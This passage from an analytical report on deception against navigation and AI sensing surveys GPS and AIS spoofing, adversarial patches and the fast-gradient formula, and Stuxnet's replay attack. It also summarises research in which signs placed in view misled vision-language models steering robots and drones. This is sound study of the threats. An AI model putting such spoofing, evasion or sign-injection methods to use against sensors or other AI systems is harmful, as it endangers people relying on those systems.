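The best evidence that spoofing works outside a laboratory comes from two field tests by a group at the University of Texas at Austin. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the group targeted its own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmodified, helicopter-like machine about five feet long, typical of those police forces used. It hovered automatically at about 60 feet, with the spoofer on a hilltop 620 metres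 away.

Once the false signals had captured the receiver, the drone's software calculated that the drone was drifting and steered it the other way to compensate. When the false signals indicated a climb, the drone descended sharply, and a safety pilot had to step in. The drone's altimeter, magnetometer and motion sensors did not prevent this. Although the drone took its height only from the altimeter, its software used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, so the false signals could still make it descend.

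Shepard and colleagues reported that they controlled the drone only for short periods, and that they had to know its true position to within metres as it moved. They wrote that making a drone crash was easy but steering it precisely was hard. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build such a spoofer from scratch with a year's work.

A year later, in June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys sent false signals to the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, about 30 miles off Italy. UT Austin reported that the team's device was about the size of a briefcase and set off no alarms. The captain's task was to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned line. The false signals made it appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as if in a current. Each time the captain corrected for this drift, he steered the real ship off the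 line. After 200 metres the team raised the false drift to two metres per second, and at 700 metres they stopped it, leaving the yacht on a course parallel to the one its instruments showed. The captain and crew knew about the experiment, but they were out of sight of land and the changes were too subtle to detect, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*.

The team later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared GPS with the compass and the ship's speed. It did not catch the slow stage before the yacht was 200 metres off course. It caught the fast stage in time in four out of five runs, which differed only in when the detector made its first check. Bhatti and Humphreys also calculated how often a well-tuned detector would miss the worst attack. If an error of 200 metres is dangerous, as in a harbour approach, it misses about nine times in ten. With a limit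 of 3 km, in a separate example, it misses about two times in three, and with 7 km almost never. A slow deception is therefore most dangerous in narrow water, where a small error can endanger the ship.

Both tests favoured the attacker in one respect. On the yacht, the spoofer was on the upper deck near the ship's antennas and received the real signals clearly, so the team always knew where the ship was. An enemy on the shore would have to track the ship and match the signals at its antennas from kilometres away. The tests show that a receiver and its crew can follow a false position without noticing, but they provide much less evidence about how often an enemy could make this happen.

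### Did Iran capture a drone this way?

Iran says it did this in December 2011, before either test, and to a much harder target. The RQ-170 was a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA flew from Afghanistan, and Iran displayed one on television, nearly intact. An unnamed engineer gave the fullest account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said his colleagues jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran at what it calculated to be its home base. He said they had picked a site at almost the same altitude as the base, and that the difference of a few metres caused the damage to the drone's underside.

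American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". The experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* gave better reasons for doubt. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam its navigation for a long time and replace an encrypted signal with one the drone would accept. One retired Air Force general called the last step "just Buck Rogers stuff". Most thought it more likely that the drone had failed and glided to a rough landing, which would also explain why Iran hid the drone's landing gear behind banners.

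Iran might have got around the encryption by jamming the military signal and spoofing the civil one, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS. Shepard and colleagues mention a conjecture that it may have been, but they call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", and nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 was built that way. The spoofing claim rests on one anonymous engineer whose side gained from it, and the denial comes from a government that had just lost a secret aircraft. Iran certainly got the drone, but whether spoofing brought it down remains unproven.

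### Warships that were not there

AIS transmits whatever position a ship, or someone pretending to be that ship, puts into it, so a forger can fake a position without deceiving a receiver. On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS appeared to show nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that they at first looked exactly like genuine broadcasts. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch and the conservation group SkyTruth, then found a pattern in the other information that AIS messages carry and searched for it elsewhere.

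Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reported position data that appeared false for over 100 warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States since August 2020, including the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and its escorts. Some of the false tracks lasted for days. Bergman had firmly established false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries, as quoted in The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*.

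Some of the tracks ran towards foreign naval bases or into disputed waters, so a government that believed them might have thought a provocation was under way. In June 2021, false tracks showed a voyage by the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the false voyage was a way of telling the crews that someone knew what they were up to. Russia is suspected, but there is no proof.

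How the false tracks arrived matters more for AI. Engadget reported that they came only through receivers on shore, while satellites picked up the ships' real positions. Bergman offered Euronews one explanation, that someone had simulated the tracks and fed them into the data stream from a shore receiver. If so, there may have been no radio signal at sea, and a warship there would have detected nothing. Only people and software that relied on the collected data would have seen the false tracks. Satellite images of the supposed positions showed empty water, which exposed the forgery.

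### Jamming and spoofing in the Gulf and the Baltic

The largest body of recent evidence comes from the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the day of the first American and Israeli strikes, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that instruments showed some of them at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian soil. By 3 March, the shipping-data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 interference events affecting 655 vessels. Most of the events lasted three to four hours. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a week later the region had more than 600 events in a single day.

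The interference continued after the opening phase of the war. The JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships, still described it as recurring on 24 September. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). The US Navy counted about 30 transits a day in September. If traffic in June was similar, most of the jammed ships cannot have been passing through the strait, and were presumably at anchor or in nearby waters.

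There is less evidence for the Baltic. Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at the shipping-intelligence firm Windward, told CNN's Hunt that the problem was "endemic" there and in the Black Sea, but gave no figure. The National reports that 98 per cent of recorded jamming events worldwide now occur in the Gulf. That is hard to reconcile with an endemic problem elsewhere, and the percentage probably depends a good deal on who counted the events and how they defined them.

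The counts do not reliably separate jamming from spoofing. A receiver that gets only noise should report no position, so a tanker that appears at a nuclear power plant suggests false signals. But MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking service, associates ships bunched at a single point with jamming, so people who work with these data every day do not all classify the interference the same way. Iran is the main suspect. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* also names the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as possible sources, since any state within range of drones and guided bombs has a reason to disrupt them. Merchant ships are mostly not the intended targets. The head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that jamming and spoofing are an easy defence against drones.

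The figures count affected receivers, so they do not show how many crews acted on a false position. Some tankers turned back and others stopped broadcasting AIS, which suggests that their crews knew something was wrong. The totals also leave out the cases that would matter most here, in which a ship drifts slowly sideways, as the yacht did. Analysts notice ships that jump onto land or sail in circles, but a slow drift would not stand out in their data. A low count of successful deceptions would therefore be weak evidence that they are rare.

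False positions are harder to detect with ship-tracking software than from a ship's bridge. On 10 March, vessels off the Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz when they were at anchor or going elsewhere. MarineTraffic discovered this by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings. The two did not match, because heading usually comes from a compass, which false GPS signals barely affect. In the invented garrison's strait, a program that counted approaching ships without making this comparison might have reported a fleet that was not coming.

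Ships can also be missing from the picture. In September, independent trackers counted fewer than ten Hormuz transits a day in each direction. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) listed three inbound and three outbound on the 17th. The US Navy's figure for the following week was about five times that daily total. Ships that had switched off AIS may account for much of the gap, though the JMIC gives both numbers without explaining the difference.

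### What the defences can do

Encryption is the strongest protection against forged signals. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable, so a spoofer cannot compose them in advance as he can civil ones. Encryption does not prevent jamming, however, and it fails if the equipment switches to civil GPS without warning when the military signal disappears. A spoofer may also be able to record an encrypted signal and rebroadcast it late without decrypting it, much as a repeater does with a radar pulse. The Christian Science Monitor mentions a leaked 2011 Air Force report that described serious weaknesses in encrypted military GPS, including ways to spoof it. Digital signatures could protect civil signals too, but in the proposals that Shepard and colleagues discussed in 2012, five minutes could pass between checks on each satellite. In that time, the yacht's slow drift would have covered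 150 metres.

Another approach uses the direction of the signals. Real signals come from satellites across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all of its signals from one place. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect this difference, and an array can reduce its sensitivity towards the spoofer. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, describes a British-made array the size of a hockey puck. Such antennas cost more and take up more room, which is a much bigger problem for a cheap drone than for a ship. An array can also suppress only a limited number of directions at once, so an enemy can respond by adding transmitters.

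Inertial navigation measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can spoof it by radio, but its errors add up too. A steady acceleration error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared grows to a position error of about 180 metres in ten minutes. That is good enough for a short missile flight, but a ship at sea for days has to correct its inertial system using an outside source, usually satellites. If a false correction stays within the system's expected error, the software will accept it.

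The remaining check is to compare the ship's reported position with its surroundings. In March a European Union naval centre told crews in the Gulf to rely more on radar and their own eyes, though it also warned that the disruption had affected radar. A crew can lay the radar image of the coast over the chart to see whether they match. Bhatti and Humphreys found that they often match badly even on a normal day, because of tides, coarse charts and small radar errors, so many crews don't trust the comparison or don't bother with it. The comparison is impossible when land is out of radar range.

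Soldiers also still train with map and compass, and Britain's maritime agency has told shipping companies to learn to work without GPS. But Major General Paul Tedman, the former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that an army brigade has about 3,000 systems that depend on space. Asked whether a brigade could fight efficiently and effectively without them, he said it could not.

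Satellite images were the strongest evidence that the phantom warships were not there, and someone who forges AIS tracks cannot change those images by radio. But the check was easy because the sea was empty. If someone had anchored cheap hulls of roughly the right shape at those positions, an analyst or a classifier would have had to judge from the image alone whether they were warships.

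## Can decoys and painted patterns fool image recognition?

A cheap hull anchored in place of a warship is an old kind of decoy, meant to look like a warship to both people and machines. Deceivers can now also calculate a pattern that makes image-recognition software misread an object that a person would still identify easily. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. These patterns work extremely well when the attacker can change the image's pixels directly, but much less well when he has to print them, fix them to a vehicle and wait for an aircraft to fly over. Dummies, junk and odd behaviour look more promising, but most of the evidence about them concerns people rather than software.

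### How a calculated pattern changes the answer

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. A neural network, the usual kind of model for image recognition, multiplies these numbers by weights, combines the results over many layers and produces a score for each possible label. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the scores are, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

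An attacker does the reverse. He leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would rise if each number in the image increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size ε is the same for every number, and small enough that a person doesn't notice the change.

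Such small changes matter because they all push the score the same way. Take a very simple model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "ship" if the total is above zero. A colour picture of 32 by 32 points contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a typical ship scores 0.5. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the score by

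3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.92

The ship now scores −0.42, so the model no longer labels it a ship. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by less than 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that these networks behave enough like one to have the same weakness.

### From one model to another

An attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradient, and an enemy will rarely have one. But he can train a substitute on similar pictures and calculate an attack against that, and the attack will often work on the real model too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes attacks that carry over between networks of different designs, between different kinds of learning software, and even between models that do different jobs.

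The simple model suggests why. Two models trained on similar pictures of ships will probably learn similar weights. If 80 per cent of their weights have the same sign, the attack pushes the second model's score the right way in 80 per cent of places and the wrong way in the other 20 per cent. The attack keeps 60 per cent of its effect and lowers the score by 0.55, which is still just enough to fool the second model.

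*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports this explanation. Calculating the gradient as if parts of the network were a plain sum made the attacks carry over better. Combined with other techniques, these attacks succeeded nearly 85 per cent of the time on average against models for ordinary photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that attacks using the sizes in the gradient as well as the signs carry over better than those using the plain sign formula.

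### RAND takes the patterns outdoors

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, considers whether an enemy could use these techniques in a war. Its scenario has an American force searching for a valuable vehicle that the enemy wants to keep hidden. The force uses cameras, radar images and intercepted radio, and relies on software because its people can examine only a small part of the material.

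The team first measured how much the enemy would need to know. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, including ships, trucks and dogs. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much information the attacker had.

| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
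|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even an attacker with neither the data nor the design reduced the model's accuracy to little better than the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten equally common labels. Keeping both secret improved accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because pictures in the set are so alike that any substitute will resemble the original, and they warn that results will differ for other models. A military collection of secret infrared or radar images should be harder to imitate.

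Two defences had drawbacks. The team kept spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use, but with three models, each learned from only a third of the data, and their accuracy under attack fell to between 10 and 12 per cent. Scrambling the pixels before the model processed them made the attacks much weaker, but also lowered the model's accuracy when not under attack by 20 per cent.

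In this test the attacker could change every pixel. To do that, an enemy would need access to the network carrying the images. The team assumed that an enemy with such access could do worse things, so they moved on to physical objects.

A team drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead pictures, then searched the video. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors. When they inserted the patches digitally into images, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only at close range. At 100 feet, for example, one detector marked the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

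Military aircraft take images from much farther away. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at that distance, which is too large to fit on any moving vehicle. They also recommended running each image through several models at different scales, because a pattern calculated for one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

The trial has weaknesses. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The 100-foot limit also applies only to that camera and those patches, because the effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers. A camera with a longer lens could record the same detail at 1,000 feet, and the pattern might work again.

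A landing ship is one of the few vehicles with a deck nearly the size of a football field. But the garrison's satellites in the invented strait use radar, which would not detect a painted pattern.

### One glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues added that even a patch that hid a moving vehicle 99 per cent of the time would give it away. Such a patch fails in one frame out of 100 on average, and video has about 30 frames a second:

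100 frames / 30 frames per second = 3.3 seconds

They explain in a note that this figure assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. The chance of staying hidden for n frames is then 0.99 to the power n, or 37 per cent for 3.3 seconds, 5 per cent for ten seconds and practically zero for a minute.

But successive frames are almost the same picture, with the same light, angle and distance, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the result stays the same for ten seconds at a time and the patch fails in one such stretch in 100, the detector finds the vehicle about once every 17 minutes, for ten seconds each time. RAND's own flights suggest this kind of dependence, because the patches worked at low heights and failed at greater ones instead of failing at random.

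The result also depends on how the software treats a single detection. Detectors produce false alarms, so a tracking program may ignore anything that appears in only one frame. If it requires three detections within five frames, independent errors in 1 per cent of frames would meet that requirement only about once every hour and a half. The 3.3-second figure therefore applies to software that can build a track from isolated detections. That should be possible on an empty road, where a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 46 metres between detections, but it would be much harder in traffic.

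RAND's conclusion about moving vehicles doesn't depend on this calculation. At useful distances, its printed patches came nowhere near 99 per cent.

### Reflectors and altered voices

Some radars make pictures by combining the echoes they receive at successive points along a flight path. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, sends radar waves straight back and appears as a bright spot in the picture. It is cheap, and one a foot wide can look brighter than nearby objects.

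Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation, using radar images of ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger scenes. Their detector scored 57 per cent on a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. With a reflector in the middle of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56 per cent.

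They judged reflectors a poor way to hide, because the bright spots also attract attention and may prompt someone to send a camera. A transmitter that imitates radar echoes, like the repeaters that deceive air-defence radars, could put false objects into the picture for both people and software, and they saw no point in limiting an attack to the software.

The signals-intelligence experiment used voice recordings. A program correctly identified Mandarin speakers in 82 per cent of them, and the team tried four ways to make it fail.

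| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise, too faint to hear | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Crude changes did more damage than the calculated attack. Reducing the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second of sound) by 10 per cent had a large effect without a listener noticing the change.

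The comparison was not entirely fair, because the calculated noise was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that identify speakers. Its designers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that a program transcribed it as "continue forward" while a person heard no difference, which static cannot do.

Calculated noise was also harder to detect afterwards. A statistical comparison clearly separated the crudely altered recordings from the untouched ones, but it did not separate those with calculated noise. The method is fragile, however. When the team played an altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio, the extra noise made the attack fail. On another radio, even the unaltered recordings arrived too noisy for the program to transcribe. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, but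 they note that such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker. They still thought voice attacks might soon matter in practice.

Overall, they found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They left decoys for future work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. The finding therefore covers only part of what the Matrix scenario requires, since a coherent false picture would probably need false objects as well as missing ones.

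Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for a NATO air-power centre, was more worried, though he ran no experiments. He points out that armies most want to use robots in enemy-controlled areas, where sending soldiers is too risky, and that the enemy there has the time and freedom to prepare the surroundings. This is consistent with RAND's results for stationary targets. Zhang and colleagues accept that very large patches could work for these, and people at an airfield who expect it to be photographed could paint its large roofs.

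In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen, who works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, used a commercial wargame to examine how much adversarial patterns would help defend an airfield from air attack if they worked. With the airfield unaltered, a reconnaissance drone found the target in one second and the attackers destroyed it in six minutes. With adversarial patterns on the target, finding it took 358 seconds and the drone had to fly within about three nautical miles. The defenders shot the drone down, and the attack failed with four aircraft lost. Chen did not test any pattern, but entered its effect into the game as a random reduction in how recognisable the target was. The game therefore shows how a delay in recognition might hurt an attacker who relies on software, but provides no evidence that paint would cause such a delay. The commander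 in the game also knew from other intelligence that a target was there, so he looked harder when the software failed.

### What newer tests change

RAND's 100-foot limit has not held up as a general rule. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report tests with printed patterns about 1.2 metres by 0.8 metres on car roofs. From 40 metres up, or about 130 feet, the detector's confidence that it had found an object fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. From a drone at 60 metres, it fell to between 21 and 75 per cent, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked best in digital tests but worse than roof patterns in physical ones. The physical results may not be new, since the paper credits them to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. They also come from only three cars and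 one 2018 detector design, which the attackers knew completely. The detector may still report a car at lower confidence, depending on the threshold its operator sets.

In one of Woo and Lee's control tests, the detector scored 56 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy when the digital images were unaltered. A calculated pattern on the roof cut this to 6 per cent, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the calculation, and the calculated pattern did reduce the detector's confidence far more. But the random pattern lowered accuracy over two-thirds as much as the calculated one, so an army could get much of that effect by covering the roof with a tarpaulin.

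Most other recent "physical" tests use scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against several families of detector, using camouflage on a 1:18 model car. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses printed camouflage on 1:24 model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a 3D-printed car in front of projected scenery and reports that the attack succeeded every time, but on very few samples. A 1:18 model photographed from two metres fills as much of the picture as a real car at 36 metres. These tests are therefore weak evidence of whether camouflage would fool a detector on an aircraft several kilometres away, where haze and vibration affect the image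 and the attacker doesn't choose the angle.

Conspicuous colours are a further problem for military patterns because they help human observers. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to defeat both drone detectors and human eyes, and criticises earlier patterns as too easy for people to spot. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses patterns closer to ordinary camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they hide anyone in the field.

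Ordinary camouflage may be enough to make image recognition mistake one type of vehicle for another. The test images in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) show real tanks, howitzers and other military vehicles under branches, nets and camouflage that works at several wavelengths. The vehicles are generally still easy to find in these close-up photographs, but telling a Leopard 2 from an M1A2 is harder. Such a mistake could make a reserve unit look like the enemy's best brigade, though the force would still be visible.

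For radar images, the evidence still comes from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found no published physical demonstration of such an attack. Their simulations are more realistic than earlier ones in assuming that the attacker does not know the angle from which the radar will look. An attacker with four reflectors and full knowledge of the model fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time. RAND's successful retraining dealt with one reflector in the middle of a vehicle, but calculated arrangements can vary, so a defender might have to retrain on many of them. On the strait, this is the research that would matter to the landing ship.

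The biggest change since RAND's study is the arrival of vision-language models, which describe pictures in words and answer questions about them. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes attacks on four small, openly available ones. In one example, a model described a picture of a tank as an ambulance. The researchers work with Thales, a French defence company.

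Zini and colleagues found it harder to make a model produce a particular description than to disrupt its description of a picture. With each pixel changed by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range, at least 93 per cent of the altered pictures got a description that no longer matched the original. When the researchers tried to produce a particular description, they succeeded between about 2 and 47 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how much they changed the picture. They had made the task hard by pairing pictures at random, so a dog in a meadow might have to be described as a lamp in a bedroom. Getting a landing ship described as a freighter could well be easier.

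The gap still matters for the Matrix scenario. If the garrison's software labels a landing ship as a bedside lamp, someone will take another look. The deceiver needs the software to keep labeling the ship as a plausible vessel, such as a freighter.

These attacks were digital and required full access to the part of the model that processes images. Many developers build on published components that an attacker can download, which makes this access easier to get. However, nobody has shown that such faint changes would still work after being printed, exposed to weather and captured through a camera lens.

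Written words work much better under those conditions. Vision-language models read text in images and can give it too much weight. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 such models by an average of 26 percentage points. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs where a robot's camera would see them. The signs misled a real robotic vehicle in at least 87 per cent of attempts. In simulation, they misled a drone choosing an emergency landing site 73 per cent of the time and an aerial object-tracking system up to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers did not need to know the model's inner workings, but they assumed that the attacker knows its task and written instructions.

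Distance limits signs too, because the camera has to be able to read them. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a simulated city, the attack's success rate against one model fell from 72 per cent to zero as the text became smaller, and to 18 per cent at the steepest viewing angle. A sign is also obvious to anyone who sees the same picture. Signs are therefore most dangerous to a small drone that flies close to the ground and makes decisions without showing anyone its video.

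### Decoys in Ukraine

A painted pattern exploits a flaw in the model, whereas a good decoy works because it has the features that the model correctly associates with a tank or a launcher. A classifier that labels an inflatable tank "tank" is doing what its developers trained it to do. The developers cannot correct this mistake without pictures of the decoy or another kind of sensor.

The war in Ukraine has produced many decoys. The first to attract wide attention were wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the copies and passed on their positions. As far as is known, people decided to fire, so the case shows that wooden decoys can fool an operator watching drone video.

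Russia has used decoy drones since 2024 to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Maurin, the soldier who made the false radio call at Pokrovsk, describes them in his October 2026 article for War on the Rocks. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya carry a lens that reflects radar waves so strongly that they resemble armed attack drones. He cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms and cost under $10,000 each. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500, so it can now afford to shoot down both the decoys and the armed drones. Ukraine has also developed its own long-range decoy to use up Russian missiles.

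Decoys are less economical on the ground. A high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs between $10,000 and $100,000. That is good value if it draws a Javelin missile, for which the Pentagon paid about $217,000 in 2021. But Ukraine can now build a small attack drone for around $400, excluding the explosive and some sensors, so even the cheapest of these inflatables costs as much as 25 drones. Maurin argues that an expensive decoy can still be worth the money if it opens a route for real troops or saves a real vehicle.

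Large numbers of decoys can also defeat a fairly good classifier. Suppose an army has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and the enemy's software identifies 90 per cent of the launchers correctly but mistakes 20 per cent of the decoys for launchers. It reports 90 launchers and 180 decoys as targets, so two-thirds of its targets are false. A stricter threshold would exclude more decoys but miss more of the real launchers.

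In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps tried to create something closer to a false local picture. During an operation called Vivaldi, a special unit used fake signatures and invented stories to mislead the Russians about where Ukrainian forces would act, and the corps retook the settlement of Nove and the heights beside it. Its commander called deception a key factor. His forces had also struck Russian electronic-warfare equipment and drone crews, and the corps says its jammers and other systems had helped suppress about 20,000 drones. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the success came from the deception and how much from the Russians being unable to see what was happening.

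None of these cases shows a decoy deceiving target-recognition software, and Maurin's evidence from Pokrovsk concerns people rather than software. He expects a new decoy to work for a short time, until the enemy has collected confirmed examples and retrained its classifiers. He also notes that outsiders cannot see the classifiers' output. Maurin develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic, which makes his caution more credible.

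### Tyres and a cardboard box

Russia may have used something like an adversarial patch on its own aircraft. Since 2023, satellite photographs have shown parked bombers with car tyres covering their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that they make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Her explanation is plausible, because a parked bomber is a large, stationary target, the kind for which RAND thought patches were feasible, and tyres break up the outline of the wings much as the random pattern covered the car roofs. But no published test shows how much the tyres help, and a human analyst can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

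In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre tells a story that involves software alone. Engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot to detect approaching people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went. One walked disguised in branches stripped from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

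The Marines had made no calculations and knew little about the model. They guessed that it had learned what walking people look like, so they made themselves look different. This is an anecdote about a prototype with less than a week of training data, and a sentry would have caught all eight Marines. It still shows how easily people can do things that a model's training data didn't cover.

A few hours of new video would probably have been enough to train the detector to recognize people hiding in boxes or doing somersaults. An enemy who tried the same trick again would have no easy way of knowing whether the detector had been retrained.

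## Can intruders change the data or the model from inside?

An intruder inside a network could check whether a detector has learned to recognise his latest trick, while an enemy outside can only guess. He also would not need physical tricks such as boxes and branches, because he could alter the detector or the pictures on their way to it. The clearest case of such an attack involved no AI. Stuxnet, a program that American officials later boasted about to The New York Times, could show the operators of an Iranian uranium plant normal readings while it strained their machines. There is far less evidence that anyone has falsified a military picture this way, although people have claimed since 2007 that it happened during an Israeli air raid.

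### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin a gas at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Iran's machines were an obsolete design and often broke. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains how the plant kept running anyway. A protection system closed valves around any failing centrifuge and opened another valve to release gas if the pressure rose too high.

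The first known version of Stuxnet attacked that protection system. It installed itself in the controllers, the industrial computers that read the sensors and work the valves, and sat between the sensors and the plant's own program. Most of the time it passed every reading through unchanged. When conditions in the plant matched a certain pattern, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop. It then shut valves so gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out.

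Engineers call this a replay attack. The plant's program kept running, but it was checking the recording, so its alarms stayed silent. The control-room screens showed the recording too. Symantec, an American security company, found that the malicious code also blocked any attempt to change the valves during an attack, so even an operator who suspected a problem could not have intervened from the control room.

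The loop would have repeated about 170 times in an hour. Software could look for such exact repetition. Communications of the ACM describes researchers trying to deny attackers the time they gain from a replay.

Replay suited Natanz unusually well. The plant had many instruments, but their readings reached the operators through the controllers, so the attacker needed to control only that channel. Normal operation at the plant also looked much the same from one minute to the next. Ship traffic in a strait keeps changing, so if an intruder replayed yesterday's radar data to the garrison, the ships on the screen would not match today's AIS broadcasts.

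### What Stuxnet needed, and what gave it away

The attackers got in through contractors, whose laptops and USB sticks were much less protected than the plant. Sooner or later the contractors carried these devices inside and plugged them in. The attackers also needed to know the plant in extraordinary detail. Each group of centrifuges had separate pressure controllers that could have opened the relief valves on their own. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure counted as normal.

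Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested the code on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas inside. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* likewise says that they needed people to build test systems that mirrored the target. Even so, this version would have become useless when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

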